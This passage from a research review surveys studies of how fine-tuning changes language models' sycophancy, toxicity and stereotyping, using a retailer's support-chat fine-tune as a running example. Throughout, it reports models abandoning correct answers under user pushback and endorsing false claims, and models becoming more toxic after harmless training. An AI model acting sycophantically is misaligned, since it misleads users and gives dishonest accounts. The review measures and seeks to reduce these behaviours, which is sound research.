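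Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) published an early recipe for direct examples in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They worked with Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters that had already been through SFT on many kinds of task. That SFT had made the models more sycophantic. The smallest repeated users' opinions 26% more often than its base model.

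Wei and colleagues took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned them into claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each training prompt, an invented professor agrees or disagrees with the claim at random, and the target answer depends only on whether the claim is true. The model therefore does best by ignoring the professor's opinion.

This works only if the model can already classify the claim correctly as true or false. Otherwise the targets are effectively random, and the model may learn to agree or disagree at random. The researchers therefore started with 100,000 examples and removed those whose claims the model misclassified when no opinion was given. One 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on a later test when trained on the filtered data, but erratic when trained without the filter.

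That test used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When asked directly, all but the smallest model rejected these nearly every time, but they tended to accept them when a user claiming to be a mathematics professor agreed with them. After fine-tuning, the three larger models rejected the sums whatever the user said, while the smallest began to accept all of them. Every sum was false, so a model that always disagreed would score as well as one that judged the claim. On opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the four models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often than before.

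The training was short, and most of the change on the sums came within 500 steps, where a step is one update on a batch of examples. On the opinion questions, sycophancy fell for about 1,000 steps and then slowly began to rise again. Wei and colleagues suggest that such simple data takes few steps to learn, which explains why longer training stops helping but not why sycophancy rises again.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, 2026) reran the method on SmolLM3-3B, a small open chat model. They used 800 true/false questions, each with and without a user's opinion, which made 1,600 training examples. Adding the opinion changed the model's answer to 24% of the test questions before training and 1% afterwards. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points with the opinion and hardly changed without it, so the model had not simply learned to give the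 same answer to every question.

The test had only 100 questions, all from the same collection as the training questions, so some of the success may be specific to that kind of question. The result held under different instructions, which was not true of every method. When the researchers trained only 32 selected attention heads on the same examples, sycophancy fell to 3% under the training instructions. Under different instructions it was 19%, and accuracy was 12 to 15 points lower than before training.

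Another attempt had uneven results. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, trained only the roughly 3% of feed-forward neurons that best predicted sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models. Their data paired questions containing a user's false belief with answers that did not agree with it. They also tried Wei and colleagues' method for comparison. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that matched the user's view, where guessing would give 50%.

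| Model and training | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 91% | 50% | 90% |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 49% | 49% | 80% |
| Selected neurons | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 99% | 75% | 99% |
| Selected neurons | 83% | 86% | 61% |

Training the selected neurons made both models less sycophantic on two topics and more sycophantic on politics. The scores of 50% are ambiguous, because a model that chose at random would also get 50%. The older method did not reduce sycophancy in the larger model here, although it had nearly eliminated it in SmolLM3.

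So the number of training examples means little unless we know how closely the test resembles them. The 703 examples of firm replies to mistaken users in the previous section may have had so little effect because that test was about opinions.

### Preference pairs with no visible sycophancy

Most training data is not about sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how such data affected the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

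Each model got 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, followed by 11 kinds of pushback, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of these challenges that made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one. It was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% in the finished model.

The DPO stage used about 260,000 preference pairs. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and a search of these found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, the preferred response was better written than the rejected one but no more sycophantic. An automatic judge rated preferred responses as agreeing with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. A developer reading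 the data would have had no reason to expect it to make the model more sycophantic.

Nearly half of the pairs came from a recipe called delta learning, in which a strong model (here Qwen3-32B) writes every preferred response and a weak model (Qwen3-0.6B) writes every rejected one. Training on these pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate to 38.1%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the weak model's responses became preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

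The prompts and responses were the same in both runs, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference. But the reversed model still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option, so the 0.6% doesn't mean it resists pressure in general. Its accuracy on the full exam also dropped from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

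### Predicting the effect from the two models

Blank and colleagues propose that, because of the DPO objective, the outcome depends on how much more sycophantic one response-writing model is than the other. DPO gives each response $y$ an implicit reward $r(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version and $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. It models the probability that $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ as $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

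Now suppose that model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two responses, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

The reward that fits the labels best is therefore $\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$, up to a constant. Training makes the student (the model in training) more likely to write whatever $C$ would write more often than $R$ would. If this carries over to situations missing from the data, such as a user pushing back, the student's sycophancy should rise with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are how often $C$ and $R$ give in to pushback.

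Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on this test, so the predictor is $\ln 22.5 \approx 3.1$, or −3.1 with the labels reversed. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on responses from other pairs of models. The table shows some of the results. All students started from the SFT checkpoint, which had a sycophancy rate of 12.5%.

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ | Student's rate |
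|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Qwen3-14B gave in to 5.3% of challenges, yet its responses produced a far more sycophantic student than those of Llama-3.1-8B, which gave in to 44.9%. The difference in sycophancy between the two models that wrote the responses mattered more than how sycophantic either one was. The smaller OLMo-2 model is more sycophantic than the larger one, and training a student to prefer its responses made the student more sycophantic than preferring the larger model's did, which helps to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size.

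Over all the pairs, the predictor accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$), but much of that fit comes from one unusual model, Qwen3-0.6B. Without the six pairs that include it, $R^2$ recalculated from the published rates is only about 0.2. The predictor is also clearly wrong for some pairs. For example, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B are almost equally sycophantic, which predicts little change, but training the student to prefer the larger model's responses raised its sycophancy rate to 21.9%. The log-ratio is therefore a good warning sign only when two models differ enormously.

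### A weak signal in every pair

Blank and colleagues also trained students on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs.

| Preference pairs | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Training on ten thousand preference pairs raised the sycophancy rate by less than two points, and it took about 75,000 to match the official DPO checkpoint, as one would expect if each pair pushes the model very slightly in the same direction. The 75,000 figure comes from one training setup, with a single pass through the data and a low learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Other settings could need more or fewer pairs.

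Such a signal is hard to filter out. Blank and colleagues recorded how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then looked for training pairs whose two responses differed in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. This is unsurprising in hindsight, because about 200,000 pairs remained and 75,000 were enough to change sycophancy. They also used a second method to search for the 25,000 pairs that most induced sycophancy, but training on these produced at most slightly more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs.

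The increase also depends on the training method. Plain SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other preference methods raised it at least as much as DPO did. SFT only teaches the student to imitate the stronger model, while preference methods also push it away from the weaker one.

The simplest remedy is to use different models to write the responses. Tülu 3's developers drew responses from a broad pool of models and had GPT judge them, and the model's sycophancy rate fell slightly during DPO, from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

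### Which training stage makes a model sycophantic?

Blank and colleagues' results seem to confirm a common view that preference optimisation causes sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested every main checkpoint of three open models, including the same Olmo 3 checkpoints, in three ways:

- The rebuttal test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it.
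- The opinion test measures how often it sides with a user's stated views, with 50% as the neutral score.
- The advice test measures how often it validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
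| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference optimisation raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of SFT, when every model has at least 85% of its final score. That percentage overstates how much sycophancy is in place on the opinion test, where a neutral model scores 50%. Counting only the points above 50%, Olmo 3 had about 68% of its final sycophancy after SFT, and most of the rest came from the last stage, reinforcement learning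 with verifiable rewards.

For Olmo 3, DPO raised sycophancy by 3.3 points on Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test and by 19.1 points on Blank and colleagues' test. The wording of the challenge probably explains much of the difference. In Blank and colleagues' main challenges, the user says only that the answer is wrong or might be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' rebuttals, the user can suggest an answer ("I think it's...") and sometimes adds a justification or a citation. When Blank and colleagues tried challenges that named a wrong option, the SFT checkpoint already gave in 97.5% of the time, which left DPO little room to raise the rate. The DPO checkpoint gave in 96.7% of the time.

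Both results can therefore be true. After SFT, Olmo 3 readily adopted a wrong answer that a user supplied, and DPO then made it more likely to abandon a right answer under pressure alone. Blank and colleagues also used easy questions with one-letter answers, while Yang and colleagues used open-ended answers that another model graded. In both studies, DPO made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give in.

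Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from SFT. This is weaker evidence than the test scores because counting examples gives them equal weight in both stages, and Blank and colleagues found that the same chosen responses had more than twice the effect under DPO as under SFT.

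The effects of the two stages are also hard to separate, because larger models that had already gone through preference optimisation wrote much of the SFT data. Some of the sycophancy that the models acquired during SFT may have come from the larger models' preference optimisation.

Human raters seem to be only partly responsible for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. Raters preferred the more agreeable response 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. The researchers did not train models on these datasets, so the effect of such a small preference on a model remains unknown.

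Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested automated judges, which many developers now use in place of human raters. They gave a judge scoring instructions that emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness or empathy, or its opposite, and used the scores to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning. Inappropriate agreement was higher when the instructions emphasised the values than when they emphasised the opposites, by 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. When they tested 20 random values, the effects were mixed.

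### From a developer's pipeline to a customer's fine-tune

The dispute over stages is about how developers build chat models, using hundreds of thousands of examples or more. A company that fine-tunes a finished chat model inherits whatever sycophancy those stages produced. The experiments on SmolLM3 and Gemma-2 are closer to the scale of that fine-tuning, but they used data designed to reduce sycophancy. The warmth experiments are closer still to the company's situation. Their 3,667 responses trained the models to validate feelings but did not cover how to treat false beliefs.

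The effect on the retailer's model depends on what its few thousand chats contain. If they are neutral on sycophancy, the Olmo 3 results suggest a small effect, since SFT on even the full set of chosen responses raised sycophancy by only 8.8 points. The retailer would also use SFT, but the comparison is rough because customers often fine-tune with a higher learning rate and several passes through the data.

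But support chats may well not be neutral, because staff often give way to keep a customer happy, for example by apologising for a late delivery when the parcel arrived on time. Those replies are direct examples of agreeing with a false claim. In SmolLM3, 1,600 direct examples removed most of the sycophancy on similar questions. A similar number might be enough to teach it, although that experiment tested only removal. Before training, the retailer could find the chats where the customer was mistaken and check how often staff said so.

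## Does ordinary fine-tuning bring back social bias and toxic language?

Fine-tuning a chat model on the retailer's support chats might bring back insults and stereotypes, even though the chats should contain very little toxic language, since support staff rarely abuse customers. The model began as a base model that learned from web text full of insults and stereotypes, and its developer then trained it to be polite. Fine-tuning might undo some of that later training.

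Toxicity and social bias need separate tests because fine-tuning can increase one while reducing the other. A model can write every nurse as a woman in polite language, and it can be abusive without treating any group worse than another.

### Toxicity after harmless training

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) ran an early direct test in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. They used LoRA to train six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft for one pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and responses.

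Each model then responded to 2,400 prompts. A thousand were chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and another thousand came from the same collection but had high scores for severe toxicity. The remaining 400 targeted race, age, gender and religion. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses above 0.5 counted as toxic. The classifier detects abuse aimed at groups, so it could miss an ordinary insult to a customer.

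| Model | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' own training had reduced toxicity in all four models that have a public base version. Fine-tuning on Dolly then raised it by 2.5 to 7.7 percentage points in all five chat models other than Llama-2. Most of the increase came from the severe prompts. On the random prompts, toxicity in those five models rose by only 0.2 to 3.2 points. An ordinary question, such as one about a parcel, is less provocative than either set of prompts.

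Five of the fine-tuned models appear, from their names, to have started from copies with compressed weights, so compression may account for a little of the change. The study also didn't fine-tune models on other harmless data as a control, so it can't show whether the change came from Dolly in particular or from further training in general.

Hawkins and colleagues offer two explanations. If fine-tuning undoes the developers' training, each model should drift back towards the toxicity of its own base model. If the models instead learn patterns from Dolly, they should all end up about equally toxic. The six models finished with toxicity rates between 5.8% and 8.8%, which fits both explanations, because the base models' rates were also fairly similar. The individual results fit the second explanation slightly better, though four models are too few to decide between the two. Llama-2 moved further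 away from its base model's rate, and Gemma-2B overshot its base model's rate by nearly four points.

Fewer refusals are unlikely to be the whole cause. Only 0.8% of responses were toxic from a version of Gemma-2-2B that another developer had altered to stop it refusing, compared with 6.0% after fine-tuning on Dolly. Perhaps the models learned from Dolly to continue offensive sentences instead of commenting on them. That would be a change more in format than in what the models associate with a group.

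*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports the toxicity of a Mistral model's responses to harmful requests, excluding refusals. After the model was trained on Dolly, its responses were more toxic on average and varied more. The average was still only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some responses scored far higher. The average could have risen even if the model's answers to the requests it already accepted stayed the same, because a model that refuses less often also answers requests it used to refuse, and those answers may be the most toxic.

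### Models that other people had fine-tuned

Hawkins and colleagues also tested 12 models that Hugging Face users had made from the same six chat models. Eight were more toxic than their originals and four were less toxic. The purpose of the fine-tuning did not reliably predict the change. Toxicity rose from 6.3% to 10.0% in an "uncensored" Llama-2, but hardly changed in a Gemma model altered to stop refusing. The largest increase, from 3.5% to 10.0%, was in a version of Phi-3-mini whose name mentions only a preference-optimisation method.

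One version of Llama-3.1-8B was trained to improve its German and another to improve its Chinese. On the severe prompts, the original model's toxicity rate was 7.2%, compared with 5.7% for the German version and 10.2% for the Chinese version. Across all the prompts, neither version's difference from the original was statistically significant.

One of the 12 was a customer-support version of Gemma-2B, which is close to what the retailer has in mind. Its toxicity rose from 1.1% to 2.4%, or from about 26 responses to 58. The same original model reached 8.8% after fine-tuning on Dolly, so support data may increase toxicity less than general instructions do. But the training settings are unknown, and a lighter training run would also produce a smaller increase.

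None of the 12 came with published safety results, so a company that downloads such a model has to measure its toxicity itself.

### Learning from another model's answers

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) tested what a student model picks up from the teacher model that wrote its training data, when the prompts are harmless. Llama-2-7B and Mixtral each answered the 52,000 Alpaca prompts. The researchers then trained these two models and Llama-2-13B on the answers for one epoch, using LoRA on compressed weights. They compared each student with an equally compressed original, which rules out compression as the cause of any difference. But they don't state whether the originals were base models or chat models, so this may not be a test of ordinary downstream fine-tuning.

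To measure toxicity, they took 300 highly toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and had each model respond 25 times to each. If $t_{ij}$ is the toxicity of response $j$ to prompt $i$, the first measure is the expected maximum toxicity:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300} \max_{j \le 25} t_{ij}$$

The second, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 responses is toxic.

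Both measures depend on the worst of 25 responses, so they are much higher than the toxicity of a typical response. After training on Llama-2-7B's answers, Mixtral's toxicity probability rose from 69.7% to 99.3%. If every prompt were equally provocative, the probability $q$ that a single response is toxic would satisfy $1-(1-q)^{25} = 0.697$ before training and $0.993$ after it, so $q$ would rise from about 5% to about 18%. The paper describes the largest increase as "up to 40%", which is a relative change in toxicity probability.

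After fine-tuning, Mixtral was more toxic than it had been before and more toxic than its teacher, whose toxicity probability was 79.7%, so it did not simply copy the teacher. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that the students forgot some of their safety training, as in the Alpaca experiment by Qi and colleagues. Longer responses may also have contributed, because they have more room for something offensive. On a separate set of prompts, Mixtral's average response grew from 148 to 346 tokens.

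### How BBQ measures stereotyping

The same study measured social bias with several benchmarks, including the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). BBQ has about 58,000 multiple-choice questions on nine subjects such as age, gender and religion. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old both contact the retailer about its app, and the question is who had trouble using it. The options are the 70-year-old (the stereotyped answer), the 25-year-old (the anti-stereotyped answer) and "unknown". The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell who had trouble, so "unknown" is correct. The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer.

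The basic score looks only at the answers that name a person:

$$s = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{stereotyped}} + n_{\text{anti-stereotyped}}} - 1$$

The bias score $s$ runs from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). For ambiguous questions, papers usually multiply $s$ by 1 minus the accuracy, so a model that rarely names anybody gets a score near zero. Some papers also multiply the result by 100.

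Now suppose that a model answers 100 ambiguous questions before and after fine-tuning.

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | $s$ | Ambiguous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 7 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| After | 70 | 18 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The ambiguous score rises by half, even though the model leans half as strongly towards the stereotype when it names a person. The product simplifies to the surplus of stereotyped over anti-stereotyped answers, divided by the number of questions, which is (7 − 3)/100 before and (18 − 12)/100 after. The surplus grew because the model named a person three times as often.

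Both numbers matter. The model does more harm because users now get 18 unfounded stereotyped answers instead of 7, but its associations have not become stronger. A low score can also be misleading. A model that picks among the three options at random scores zero, even though it makes unfounded claims about people two-thirds of the time.

### More toxic but less stereotyped

The next table shows how both properties changed in the experiment by Shimabucoro and colleagues. The BBQ column gives the average score on ambiguous questions (times 100) across the six subjects for which they published scores.

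| Student | Teacher | Toxicity probability | BBQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Itself | 79.7% → 69.0% | 6.9 → 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mixtral | 79.7% → 88.7% | 6.9 → 5.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B | 72.3% → 91.7% | 11.1 → 9.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | Mixtral | 72.3% → 93.3% | 11.1 → 10.5 |
| Mixtral | Llama-2-7B | 69.7% → 99.3% | 11.4 → 7.3 |
| Mixtral | Itself | 69.7% → 80.7% | 11.4 → 12.7 |

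Toxicity rose and the BBQ score fell in all four cases where the student learned from a different model. Of the two models that trained on their own answers, Mixtral became worse on both measures, while Llama-2-7B became less toxic with almost no change in its average BBQ score.

The changes for individual subjects also differed widely from the averages. When Llama-2-13B was trained on Llama-2-7B's answers, its score fell from 29.1 to 22.0 on age but rose from 7.7 to 13.9 on disability. Since these are scores on ambiguous questions, the falls could mean that the students leaned less towards stereotypes or chose "unknown" more often.

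Developers can reduce a model's toxicity by choosing less toxic training answers. In one study, researchers collected responses from five models to about 51,000 prompts, roughly a fifth of them toxic, and kept the least toxic response to each. Training on these responses lowered toxicity by up to 40%.

### Chat models before and after fine-tuning

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) ran a larger direct test of social bias in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two popular sets of harmless conversations, producing 235 versions, and tested these on all nine subjects in BBQ. They compared LoRA with three other methods that use little compute and leave the original weights fixed. IA3 rescales signals inside the network, while prompt-tuning and P-tuning learn vectors that act like extra words in the prompt.

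LoRA and IA3 mostly preserved or improved the models' BBQ results, while the two prompt-based methods often made them worse. Among the original models, Llama 3 was fairly stable, Qwen2.5 improved a little and Mistral varied the most. Changes in how a model handled harmful requests did not reliably predict changes in its BBQ results. Results on sexual orientation and nationality were among the most sensitive to fine-tuning, and an overall average could hide the damage there.

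Taraghi and colleagues then fine-tuned 96 more models on programming tasks. These models also did worse on BBQ overall than the original models, and they differed little from models trained on conversations under matching settings. The subject of the training data therefore seems to matter less than the method and the original model.

The riskier methods, prompt-tuning and P-tuning, are also rare. Of the roughly 50,000 models found on Hugging Face that were fine-tuned with parameter-efficient methods, only about 1,100 used either one, while about 48,000 used LoRA.

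Other studies disagree about whether LoRA itself is bad for fairness. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports two problems with LoRA at low rank, where the added matrices are very small. Models trained to be less toxic tended to keep their old toxicity, and classifiers were less accurate for under-represented groups. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on language and image tasks and found no consistent pattern. LoRA treated groups less equally in some cases, but in many others it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer.

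These results are compatible if LoRA at low rank mainly learns less from the data, which would make it harder to remove toxicity from a model but easier to keep a polite model polite. This can't be the full explanation, because prompt-tuning also trains very few parameters and disturbed the models more. Toxicity also rose after fine-tuning on Dolly with LoRA, so using LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model will stay polite.

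### What post-training does to a base model

Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 start from base models and show what a developer's post-training adds. This helps in judging what later fine-tuning could remove, but the comparisons don't test whether fine-tuning removes it.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions where two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven mixtures, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in equal steps. Every model went through SFT, and some then went through DPO, reinforcement learning or both. The researchers ran three bias benchmarks on the results:

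- BBQ, with the ambiguous score described above.
- CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with one that differs only in the group it mentions. The score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, so 0.5 is neutral.
- DiscrimEval, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The score is the average effect of age, gender and race on the log-odds of a "yes".

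In the table, the number before each arrow is the base model's score, and the number after it is the average score of its trained versions. The models answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | DiscrimEval (group stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.109 → 0.153 | 0.675 → 0.635 | 0.023 → 0.023 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 → 0.181 | 0.527 → 0.508 | 0.071 → 0.052 |
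| OLMo-2-7B | 0.178 → 0.179 | 0.686 → 0.659 | 0.033 → 0.037 |

CrowS-Pairs scores fell slightly in every model, while BBQ scores rose in one, fell in another and stayed the same in the third. The DiscrimEval effects are small. An effect of 0.05 changes a chance of approval near 50% by just over one percentage point.

After SFT on the eleven mixtures, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% of the answers that matched one of the two parties. Yet its BBQ and CrowS-Pairs scores stayed fairly stable. Its DiscrimEval scores varied more, particularly when nearly all the answers in the mixture came from one political group, but in no consistent direction. A large change in a model's stated opinions is therefore a poor predictor of a change in stereotyping.

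Opinions also spread from teacher to student more directly than stereotyping or toxicity did in the Mixtral experiment. Liu and colleagues trained student models only on a teacher model's answers to maths, exam and common-sense questions, and the students' opinions still moved towards the teacher's.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their chat versions in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*. They conclude that the base models are more biased on BBQ, but their scores support this only for Qwen. From base to chat, the bias score fell from 12.0 to 4.3 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 10.9 to 3.7 for the 14-billion one. It stayed at 6.1 for Llama-70B, and rose from 2.3 to 8.6 for Llama-8B and from 2.2 to 11.9 for Mistral-7B. The smaller base models may have low scores because they understood the questions poorly, since answers close to random give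 a score near zero.

The same researchers had the models rate invented job applicants, tenants and others whose descriptions varied in several ways at once. The chat models often favoured groups that people tend to disadvantage. In the hiring task, the chat models were less likely to hire men than women, and the Llama and Mistral models preferred African American applicants to white ones. The human respondents showed neither preference. In the tenant task, the base version of Llama-70B rated trans women 0.18 points below men on a five-point scale, close to the human respondents' gap of 0.21 points. The chat version rated trans women 0.05 points above men.

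Weeber and colleagues think words like "trans" trigger approving answers that the models learned in post-training. Consistent with this, *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in four of five sizes of Qwen2.5, the chat version gave kinder and more socially approved survey answers than the base version. If ordinary fine-tuning weakened that tendency, a hiring tool's preferences could shift or even reverse. An employer would need to test the fine-tuned model on actual hiring decisions, because BBQ might not show the change.

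### Do old associations resurface?

When a BBQ score rises after fine-tuning, people usually suspect that fine-tuning has brought back the base model's stereotypes, which post-training had only suppressed. But the score can also rise because the model answers "unknown" less often, even if its associations haven't changed. In the example of 100 questions, if the lean had stayed at 0.40 while the "unknown" answers fell from 90 to 70, the ambiguous score would have tripled, from 0.04 to 0.12.

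There is good evidence that associations survive post-training. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model linked "he" than "she" to a given occupation. Averaged over 40 occupations, this gap fell from 40.9% in the base version of Mistral-7B to 34.1% in the chat version. In Falcon-40B, it fell only from 30.9% to 29.5%. The pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the two versions of each model.

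Chat models also lean towards stereotypes when they can't answer "unknown". In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) removed that option from BBQ. On ambiguous questions about gender, Llama-3.1-8B then scored 0.173, meaning it chose the stereotyped person about 59% of the time. All five models in the study leaned the same way. The stereotypes are therefore already present before fine-tuning, and a model that says "unknown" less often afterwards will show more of them.

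Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less likely to abstain, as the HotpotQA experiment showed. If the ambiguous score rises after fine-tuning, the simpler explanation is therefore that the model answers "unknown" less often, unless its other answers also lean more to one side than before.

The resurfacing explanation has two further problems. If fine-tuning returned a model to its base state, it should lower the BBQ scores of Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, whose base versions scored lower. Sivakumar and colleagues also note that earlier studies of small models such as BERT mostly found little correlation between a model's bias before and after fine-tuning. However, those studies often measured bias differently at the two stages, which could have hidden a real connection.

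Toxicity tests differ in that they have no "unknown" option for models to stop choosing. Forgetting is still a plausible cause of the toxic output, though the models may also have learned a new way of responding.

Publishing the two parts of the BBQ score separately would settle many cases. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this for a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of decisions. The model answered 97% of ambiguous questions correctly, and when it did name a person, it went against the stereotype 57% of the time. OpenAI's o1 did so only 18% of the time, so even a carefully trained model can lean heavily towards stereotypes when it names a person. Showing what the fine-tuning changed would require both figures for the original model, not a comparison with o1.

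The retailer could test its own model this way by writing a few hundred ambiguous questions about customers, such as who is likely to return an item unpaid or need help with the app, and counting all three kinds of answer before and after training. Some of the questions should contain the mistakes that customers make. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added errors typical of English learners to about 20% of the words, Llama-3.1-8B's lean rose from 0.173 to 0.232 without any fine-tuning. Training on text with such errors reduced the increase, so training on an archive of hurried customer messages might help a little.

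## Does fine-tuning make a model reveal text it has memorised?

The retailer's archive is full of customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, so a model trained on it might give one customer's phone number to another. The model may also have memorised pretraining text, such as passages from novels, that the chat version no longer repeats, and fine-tuning could bring some of it back. Both leaks depend on memorisation, unlike a breach of contextual privacy.

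### Membership, extraction and canaries

The mildest test is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in the training data. One common method compares how probable the text $x$ is under the original model and the fine-tuned one:

$$\text{ratio}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

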